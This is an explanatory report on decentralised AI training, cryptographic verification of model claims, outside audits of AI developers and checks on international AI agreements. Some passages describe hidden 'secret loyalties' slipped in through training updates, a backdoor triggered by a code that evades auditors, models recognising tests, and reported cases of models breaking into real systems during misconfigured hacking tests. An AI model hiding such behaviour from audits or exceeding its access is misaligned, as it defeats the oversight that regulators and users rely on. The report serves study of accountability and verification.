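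Those results are also large. For a text of 4,096 tokens, neighbouring parts of Pluralis's 2026 model would otherwise have to exchange 671 million bits, which would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis built the model so that the numbers in these results always follow a pattern that sender and receiver both know. Similarly, a ship's position takes two numbers instead of three if we know it is at sea level. The machines send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the receiver works out the rest exactly.

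Splitting a model across machines becomes easier as the model grows. If the list of numbers that represents each token doubles in length, the traffic between machines doubles but the calculation within each machine quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. However, a very large model might need to be split into more parts, and each extra part adds another delay as data crosses the internet.

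*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for a group to train and run a model without ever assembling its weights in one place. Because no contributor would have enough of the model to run it alone, the group could charge for its use, which would help pay for the next model. However, the public could no longer download it.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than ordinary training does. Contributors download a recent version of the model, have it attempt problems, and send back the text of its attempts. A smaller group of machines uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The contributors' version can be two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a newer one downloads. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the contributors' machines used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

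### Five runs and their results

The table shows the best-known runs. Only Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B date from 2026. The compute figures for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B were calculated by assuming six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Year | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved participants at a time, with 112 H100s |
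| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | More than 800 machines, open to anyone |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total and 17 at a time, open to anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines in total and about 60 at a time, open to anyone with a suitable card, plus Pluralis's own |

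The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reported that INTELLECT-1 was trained on computers in the United States, Europe and Asia. The computers trained for 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) names the project's donors, who included individuals and companies such as Hugging Face.

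Lidin and colleagues, who built Covenant-72B, tested it and several other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent and Consilience 24.2, although Consilience was four times as large and used almost five times as much compute. Nous Research, which developed Consilience, had a more modest aim for the run. The company writes in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run confirmed it could train a model of that size over the internet, and that it would now concentrate on quality.

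Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took almost twice as much compute to train. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense, and its chat version scored 64 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 79 percent for a similar-sized model from an ordinary data centre. The comparison with Llama 2 also slightly overstates the network's achievement, because Covenant-72B's developers could use training data that others had improved since 2023. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

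Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. They caution that the cause may lie in reinforcement learning research in general rather than in the use of scattered computers.

Pluralis-8B tested whether home hardware could train a model at all. More than half of the contributors' machines had an Nvidia gaming card, either the RTX 4090 or 5090. Over the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s. Its training error stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a data centre, which covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 updates. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not any loss of quality from compression.

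Pluralis also did much of the computing itself. Contributors could hold only the middle parts of the model, while Pluralis ran the first and last parts on 24 machines that supplied 30 percent of the computing power. It ran another 20 machines in the middle, and if those were equally powerful, Pluralis supplied about 56 percent of the total. Its machines also did all the averaging, and since it had machines in every part of the network, it held a complete copy of the model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

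### Was distrust the obstacle?

The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience handled distrust by choosing who could take part. The other three runs were open to strangers, and each used a different method to check them. None of them used zero-knowledge proofs of training. At a thousandfold overhead, proving every training step of Covenant-72B would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much compute as xAI used to train Grok 4.

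*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a network that used TOPLOC's activation fingerprints to check that contributors had run the right model. The check works for reinforcement learning because contributors run a model and return text, while ordinary training has no equally simple output to check.

Covenant-72B's organisers judged whether each contribution was useful instead of whether the contributor had computed it correctly. A validator measured the model's error on a small sample of text, applied one contributor's update, and measured the error again. Larger reductions in error earned contributors higher scores and made their work more likely to be included. Each contributor also had its own share of the training data. If an update helped more on random text than on that share, the contributor had probably copied someone else's work, so it received a negative score. The system also scaled down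 unusually large updates so that no single contributor could dominate the average.

This kind of openness leaves some work unused. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, but only 16.9 of the submissions went into the model, so the network did about 44 percent more training than it used. Some of the excess was deliberate, because the organisers wanted replacements ready when someone dropped out.

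When a machine joined, Pluralis used a central server to confirm that it had enough memory and a fast enough connection and was running an unmodified copy of the software. The server then issued a signed credential that other machines could check without contacting the server. After that, Pluralis had no direct way to confirm that a machine was doing its work honestly, though it could refuse to renew the credentials of one that misbehaved.

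Records of attempts to join Pluralis-8B are the best evidence of what held these networks back. The server received 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses and rejected nearly all of them. Of the rejections, 89 percent occurred because the run was full, 10.5 percent because the request was malformed, and less than 0.5 percent for all other reasons combined, including modified software. Many requests came from computers retrying until a place opened, but 404 of the 612 addresses never got in.

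Pluralis could not let everyone join. When contributors joined, the shared directory that machines used to find one another became about ten times slower. Adding more copies of each part of the model would also have made the copies drift further apart between averaging rounds. Even perfect proof that contributors were honest would not have solved either problem.

Covenant-72B, by contrast, attracted fewer participants than planned, probably because few people have a server with eight B200s. Its organisers extended the training schedule as a result. Participants also seem to have needed fast connections. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and every participant downloaded up to 19 of them per round. This would take about ten minutes at the 500 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues give as the limit, but they report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The actual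 connections were probably several times faster.

Epoch AI judged in December 2025 that problems of trust and coordination would not ultimately prevent training at scale. Its article supports this with examples of networks that cope with unreliable machines, which is easier than coping with dishonest ones. The runs so far support its judgement. Checks that take little compute let organisers open the runs to anyone instead of only approved participants, while the size of the runs depended on coordination, connections and chips.

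That could change if a network trained a model worth attacking. Nobody gains much by sabotaging a model that is three years behind the best. If millions of people relied on a network's model, a contributor might submit updates that reduced its error on ordinary text while slowly teaching it a secret loyalty. Covenant-72B's scoring would reward those updates as long as they reduced the error.

### How far behind the networks are

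In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI thought decentralised runs were unlikely to catch up this decade.

At those rates, the gap shrinks fourfold a year. A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Epoch AI says five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. Rounding probably explains the difference. The three runs it compared used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the gap could be from 800-fold to 8,000-fold. Parity would come at the end of 2030 on the shorter estimate and in mid-2031 on the longer one.

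The 2026 runs fell short of this trend. At 20-fold annual growth, a run one year after Consilience 40B would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used about a tenth as much. A far larger run may follow. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for one on the network that trained Covenant-72B.

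Even with better software, a network needs people to supply the chips. Epoch AI uses two older projects to estimate how many it might attract.

Folding@home simulated proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak, it performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network that fast could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's but only a twenty-fifth the size of Grok 4's. Kryś and colleagues note that the project had about 280,000 graphics processors but warn against converting its speed directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of computation.

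Bitcoin attracts equipment by paying for it, and its network has about $30 billion worth of machines and infrastructure. These machines can't train AI, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as large as Grok 4's.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. But if they grew 20-fold a year, they would be 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 16 times what the Bitcoin-sized network could support. If Epoch AI's ceilings are right, decentralised runs would stop growing before they caught up with the frontier.

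The world has much more compute than either comparison implies. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents, with less than 2 percent at the largest single site. It thinks a significant fraction of the total may be idle for long periods. However, much of the idle capacity probably belongs to the five hyperscalers, whose power the networks are meant to reduce.

Researchers also disagree about whether the methods would work at the frontier. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's later article is more optimistic. It estimates that stronger compression would have allowed a run 64 times as large as INTELLECT-1, and that continuing to train while the computers exchanged data would have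 allowed another fourfold increase. The resulting run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Covenant-72B's much stronger compression suggests that larger runs are possible, but nobody has tested these methods near the frontier. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most systems still address only one of the problems.

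### Renting chips instead of pooling them

A group that wants to train a modest model can often rent the chips it needs. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a model with 3.8 billion weights on eight rented B200 chips in 43 hours. At the same price per operation, training Pluralis-8B would have cost about $20,000, Covenant-72B about $310,000 and Grok 4 about $330 million. Large runs are harder to manage, so the true costs would be higher.

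Universities can do the smaller training runs on their own. Stanford's Marlowe cluster used 192 H100s to train a model with 32 billion weights, according to Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, those chips could complete Pluralis-8B's training in less than five days.

So far, strangers have pooled their computers for training runs that one well-funded laboratory could have paid for. Pooling would matter more for a run costing tens of millions of dollars, which few universities could afford. But somebody would still have to pay for the chips and electricity, whatever checks the network used.

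Kryś and colleagues point out that leading developers can also use anything the networks invent, so better methods won't necessarily narrow the gap. Developers also need these methods less, because they can buy faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 data centres, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits a second, 100 million times as much as a 60-megabit home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

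### Alternatives that do not need to match the frontier

In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center argue that alternatives can be useful without matching the leading developers. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and examined nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They acknowledge that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but found working systems everywhere else.

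Their evidence comes largely from people who believe in these projects, and the builders of three of them, OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI, wrote their own case studies. A system can also work and still have few users. Still, two of the three illustrate what a project can do without a frontier model.

OpenMined develops software that lets researchers analyse data without obtaining a copy. A hospital that won't hand its records to an AI company might allow an approved calculation on them, or train a model on its own computers and share only the changes to the weights. Kryś and colleagues think this may give decentralised training an advantage over the leading developers, because people hold far more private data than those developers can collect. The shared changes can reveal something about the records, so hospitals would need to protect the changes too.

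The Ethereum Foundation supports a public blockchain that could keep the accounts and release the payments for a network of chip owners, in place of a company. The blockchain does not provide the chips or train the model, so it is useful for AI mainly in combination with other systems.

People have also pooled computers to run models, which is much easier than training them. With BigScience's *Petals*, each participant loads part of an open-weight model, and their computers run it together. Petals can run Llama 3.1 405B, which is far too large for a home computer, and it produces up to six tokens a second with Llama 2 70B. That is fast enough for a conversation, but at that speed an AI agent that had to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before acting would take almost half an hour.

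*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a similar system for an organisation that wants to combine its own machines. The organisation decides when to change models and where its data goes. It doesn't need proofs or deposits, because it already trusts its own machines.

Systems like these can reduce a provider's power over its customers. A hospital that can run a good enough model elsewhere is harmed less if its provider raises prices or closes its account. These systems offer much less protection against someone who uses a far more capable model to break into computers or speed up AI research.

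These networks also depend on open-weight models. Petals runs models that Meta and others trained. If such companies stopped publishing their models, the networks could not yet offer a close substitute. Covenant-72B, the best fully trained model that a network open to strangers has produced, is roughly three years behind.

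## Can verification let outsiders hold a dominant developer to account?

Volunteer networks trail the frontier by about three years, so most people will keep using models that a few companies own. Verification could still make those companies more accountable by letting outsiders check claims about models they never see.

Outsiders currently have to trust the company about even basic facts. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves to the public.

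### From the auditor's test to the hospital's answer

Suppose one company supplies a medical model to most of a country's hospitals and keeps the weights secret. The health regulator wants to be sure that hospitals get the version its auditor tested.

1. The company commits to the weights and publishes the commitment. With FlashProve this is a 6.5 MB file that serves for roughly 16 million requests.
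2. The auditor sends 5,000 patient cases with known diagnoses. The company returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. The regulator approves the version that the commitment identifies.
4. Hospitals later pick some of their answers at random, and the company has to prove those against the same commitment.

The company has to publish the commitment before it sees the test cases. Otherwise it could train a special version on them and commit to that.

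At FlashProve's overhead, proving the auditor's 5,000 answers would take as much computation as producing 350,000 to 475,000 ordinary ones, which a company with millions of users could handle. The hospitals' random checks would also take little computation, since a small sample is enough to expose frequent cheating.

A doctor who checks a proof learns that the answer came from the approved version of the model, but not that the answer is right. The regulator learns that its test results still apply to the product on sale. It also learns when the company changes the model, because new weights need a new commitment.

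The company might agree to the arrangement because it reveals almost nothing to rivals about how the model works. A rival that is also a customer can still check that it gets the same model as everyone else.

The proofs also have to cover the hidden instructions that a company adds to each user's question, because the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. If the company could change these freely, it could tell the model to favour one drug maker's products, and every proof would still pass. The company should therefore commit to the instructions as well, and the auditor should test the model with them in place.

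FlashProve shows that the proofs are feasible, but Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, so the test did not involve auditing a secret model. FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one as a reference, and both gave the same result on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare the three by hand, preferably someone outside the company that the proofs are meant to check.

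### Questioning a system without copying it

To prove that its model produced an answer, the company has to run the model on the auditor's question, so the company sees the test. An auditor who wants to reuse the test next year needs another method.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that auditors could test a company's model inside a secure enclave. The company would load its weights and the auditor its test, both would approve the code that runs, and only the agreed results would come out. The enclave could also confirm that the tested weights match the deployed ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government. A company has fewer resources than a government, but if the machine is in the company's own data centre, the company has the kind of physical access that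 attackers have used to defeat several enclaves.

A test also can't show what a model did with real users. An auditor needs the company's records for that, and they contain private conversations. OpenMined's software could let the auditor query those records without taking a copy. The auditor writes a small program, such as one that counts how often the model recommended surgery to men and to women with the same symptoms. The company reads the program, runs it on its own machines and returns only the totals.

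Even totals can reveal a person's private information. If an auditor asks how many of 1,000 patients have a disease, then asks again about the same group minus one person, the difference between the answers shows whether that person has it. Adding random noise to the totals would prevent this, but it would also hide small differences between men and women. The company could also refuse awkward questions or run the program on falsified records. If it committed cryptographically to the records as they accumulated and proved that the program ran on all of them, auditors could detect later tampering, but the company could still refuse questions.

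*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the secret material among many auditors. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company may want to hide this text because a competitor could train its own model on it. TRUST splits the reasoning into segments and sends them to auditors, which include computer programs, language models and human experts. The auditors put down deposits and vote on whether each segment is sound. The design is meant to prevent anyone from reconstructing the company's methods from the segments.

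In tests on several models, TRUST reached 72.4 percent accuracy, 4 to 18 percent above the methods it was compared with, and it withstood the corruption of 20 percent of the auditing. More than a quarter of its judgements were still wrong, so it might help an auditor decide where to look, but it is hardly reliable enough for a regulator to base a fine on. A model's written reasoning can also be misleading, since it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

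### Proofs about training data

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a company trained a model on its articles. The company could commit to a sorted list of the hashes of all its training documents. To show that an article isn't on the list, it would reveal the two neighbouring entries that the article's hash would fall between. If the hash were 500, for example, and the list went straight from 480 to 530, the article couldn't be there. The newspaper would learn almost nothing about the other documents.

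Changing one comma changes the hash, though, so the newspaper could rule out exact copies but not lightly edited ones. The list is also of little use unless the company proves that it trained the model on those documents and no others. A full proof of training would show that, but so far it is practical only for small amounts of fine-tuning.

Even a full proof would not reveal indirect copying. If the company distilled its model from another developer's model that had been trained on the newspaper's articles, those articles would influence the company's model without appearing on the list.

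Proof of where data came from also doesn't show that the data are correct. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can confirm which website the report came from, but not whether it is raining in New York. Likewise, a proof that training records came from a certain hospital wouldn't show that its doctors had made the right diagnoses.

### The specification gap

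Allen and colleagues describe a driver who wants a car to stop at stop signs. A programmer turns that wish into software that uses camera images to decide when to brake. A proof can show that the software produced a given decision from a given image. If the software fails to recognise a sign behind a branch, the car doesn't stop, but the proof is still valid. The specification gap is this difference between what a proof establishes and what people want to know.

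A medical example from Huang and colleagues shows how testing can miss the gap. Two models assess the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes, and both correctly give him 2 points. One reads about his high blood pressure in the notes, while the other infers it from a raised creatinine level, a sign of kidney trouble. Given a patient with high blood pressure and normal creatinine, the second model could miss a point and fail to recommend treatment the patient needs. A proof would be equally valid for either model, with either patient.

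A dominant developer could prove some claims about its model's fairness, such as that the model had the same error rate for men and women on a fixed set of cases. Someone would still have to choose the cases and decide whether equal error rates are the right standard, and the developer would have a strong interest in making both choices itself.

Secret loyalties are harder to detect because whoever plants one wants it to stay hidden during tests. If a loyalty activates only when a question contains a certain ten-digit code, an auditor who tries a million codes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the auditor misses it, every hospital could use a proof of the model's identity to confirm that it was running the audited version, but that version would still contain the loyalty.

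Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models is low, but acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model can tell a test from real use in a hospital, a proof that the same weights ran in both doesn't show that it behaves the same way in both. Checking that requires people who can study the weights and the training process.

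### Undeclared computation

Proofs that let customers check the answers they receive do not cover anything a company runs only for itself. Anthropic's August report also assessed an internal system called Model 2, which as of July 2026 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the best model the company sold. Customers had no answers from Model 2 to check. Such internal models matter most if the worry is that a developer will use AI to speed up its own research or gain power.

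Scher and Thiergart suggest that the company keep a record of what its chips did and that inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs. The company would then have to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden training run.

The share of compute left unaccounted for would have to be very small. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that, running for 90 days at 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100, comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice what it took to train GPT-4. Even an inspector who knew about all the chips and could account for 99 percent of their compute would have missed enough to train a large model.

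Gaps can also be unintentional, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests that were meant to be simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

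The search had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found nothing else as serious.

A cryptographic commitment to the original 141,000 transcripts would have shown that nobody had tampered with them, but the fourth case wasn't among them. Preparing for an outside audit led to its discovery.

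### Refusal and failed checks

A small provider that refuses to be checked may lose its customers to one that agrees, but a dominant provider may lose none. If a hospital has no good alternative, it will keep paying a company that offers no proofs, and may keep paying one whose proofs have failed. In Pettit's terms, exposure reduces a company's impunity only if a customer, regulator or court can act on it.

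In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

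Cryptography would help with independence, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who checks it or on their personal ties. It would not give outside checkers authority over the developer. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't turn away its government supervisors.

New laws might not give regulators much authority either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Under such a law, a regulator might still have to let a model stay on the market after the developer's proof failed verification.

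### What METR learned from access

Audits based on access have gone much further than cryptographic ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents inside these companies operating outside their developers' control. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

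Access to non-public material also let METR challenge Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on less evidence. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that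 Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So someone who read only the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, and the public found out because Anthropic chose to do neither.

Anthropic has since given up that veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds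 that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, published the same day, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

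Readers still have to trust METR's account of what it saw, though cryptography could have reduced the need for that trust a little. Anthropic could have committed to the internal report paragraph by paragraph, then published it with a hash in place of each withheld paragraph. Anyone could then have confirmed that the remaining text matched what METR had read, and counted the missing paragraphs. If Anthropic had also committed to the monitoring records, METR could have chosen examples at random, and Anthropic could not have replaced the embarrassing ones.

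No proof could have replaced the reviewers' judgement, because they had to imagine how a dangerous model might behave and decide whether Anthropic's tests would detect it. METR and Anthropic also sometimes accepted the same evidence but disagreed about what it showed, as in the argument about Opus 4.6. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Cryptography could help make tests repeatable by letting a second evaluator confirm that it was testing the same model version as METR.

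### Why narrow facts are still useful

Courts and regulators often need to decide whether a company did a specific thing that it had promised or that the law required, which is a narrower question than whether its AI is safe.

The hospital's contract could require the company to give 30 days' notice before changing the model, or pay a refund. With cryptographic proofs, the hospital wouldn't have to hire experts to argue that the answers had changed. An answer whose proof didn't match the approved version would be strong evidence that the company had changed the model, so the dispute would be about the refund.

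Commitments are also useful after an accident. If a patient dies after getting bad advice from a model, a court could order the company to hand over the version it was using that day. The company could not substitute a safer version, because the weights would have to match the published commitment. Experts could then study the right model for flaws, including kinds that no proof rules out.

Commitments could also make whistleblowers easier to believe. Suppose an employee leaks a training record showing that managers ordered a model to be given a secret loyalty, and the company calls the record a forgery. If the company had earlier committed to its training records, and the employee also leaked the hashes linking this record to that commitment, anyone could confirm that the record was genuine. The employee would also show outsiders what to look for, which the commitment alone can't do. Scher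 and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims about AI, including how companies develop their models.

A company that expects leaks might keep incriminating records out of the commitment, or refuse to make one. A law could treat a missing proof as a failed one. For example, a hospital supplier that refused to show which model it was using would face the same penalty as one caught switching models, and the hospital wouldn't have to prove that a switch had happened.

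## Can verified agreements between rivals weaken the pressure to centralise?

A law can make a company submit to checks, but no court can force the United States or China to do so. Even if both governments wanted to slow AI development, each would have a reason to keep racing as long as it couldn't tell whether the other had slowed down. That race is one of the main reasons given for export controls and for merging national projects, so an agreement that each side could check might weaken the case for both.

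*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US vice president JD Vance on whether to pause dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

### When keeping an agreement pays

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it, although both would prefer a deal that held.

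Verification can change this by making a secret violation risky. Suppose a government gains G if it breaks a limit unnoticed and loses L if others detect the violation, which happens with probability q. Breaking the limit then brings an average of (1 − q)G − qL, so compliance pays when:

q > G/(G + L)

Suppose a party gains 10 (G) from a violation that goes undetected and loses 30 (L) from one that is caught. The probability of detection (q) must then exceed 25 percent to deter it, so inspectors can miss most violations and still deter them. But if a violation could bring a decisive military advantage, raising G to 270 while L stays at 30, inspectors would have to catch more than 90 percent.

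The formula assumes that a government caught cheating loses what it gained. If detection comes too late to reverse the gain, complying is the better choice only when q exceeds G/L, or 33 percent in the original example. If G is also larger than L, even certain detection won't deter a violation. False alarms also raise the required q. If a government that keeps the agreement still has a 5 percent chance of suffering the penalty, q has to exceed about 29 percent instead of 25.

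Several weak checks can add up to a much stronger one. Three independent checks that each catch 10 percent of violations will together catch 27 percent, and six will catch 47 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification and describes them as largely independent. It also suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can, so a government couldn't escape detection just by turning inspectors away.

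### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart start with how to verify where the chips are. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, a chip could exchange signals with servers in known places. Because signals take time to travel, a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

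Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, which is harder because governments and companies want to keep their models and data secret. Harack and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. While a data centre works, its chips or devices on its network produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data it uses.
2. The owner later sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and continue to watch.
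3. The neutral centre confirms that they match the commitments and runs each side's tests on them.
4. Only the results come out.

This procedure avoids expensive zero-knowledge proofs, but both governments then have to trust the security of a building and its machines.

The table combines estimates from Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues.

| Check | Role of cryptography | Readiness |
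|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, inspections and cameras | None needed | Possible now, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | None needed | Possible with little preparation, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Security features already in chips | Signatures and commitments | Available on some leading chips, but may not withstand attacks by a state |
| Devices on data-centre networks | Commitments to traffic | Perhaps several months of focused work, but time and cost at full scale are unknown |
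| Power sensors | None in the measurement itself | Unsolved technical problems |
| Neutral data centre | Checks data against commitments | A few years of serious effort |
| New security features in chips | Signatures and commitments | Several years before enough chips have them |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could within about five years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, though physical access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until that research has made substantial progress. These are experts' judgements, and nobody has tested a complete system against a government trying to cheat.

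### Prototypes and diplomacy in 2026

Research in 2026 has mostly produced parts of such a system. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that hashes everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. It sends only the hashes to the foreign inspector, while the owner keeps the data. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and a secure facility repeats the work behind them. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

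Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made. An optical splitter gives the owner an identical copy of the signal going to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also scrambles the timing and labels of outgoing messages, because an operator could use them to smuggle out secret results. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving a known data centre, but it can't stop the work itself or find a hidden data centre.

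Inspectors may also be able to check workloads by measuring electric current. In a November 2026 experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* recorded the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference and other work. Some recordings included episodes of training hidden inside declared inference. A real inspector would have to interpret readings from thousands of chips, and the operator might deliberately disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart expect classification by power use to be difficult against a state, but easier if inspectors can briefly see the code and learn what power pattern honest work produces.

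Governments could use checks on compliance with chip export controls now and learn from them before they negotiate a broader agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

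Diplomats have made slower progress. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which promised to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter aisafetychina. In September they added a channel for reporting serious incidents, but it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

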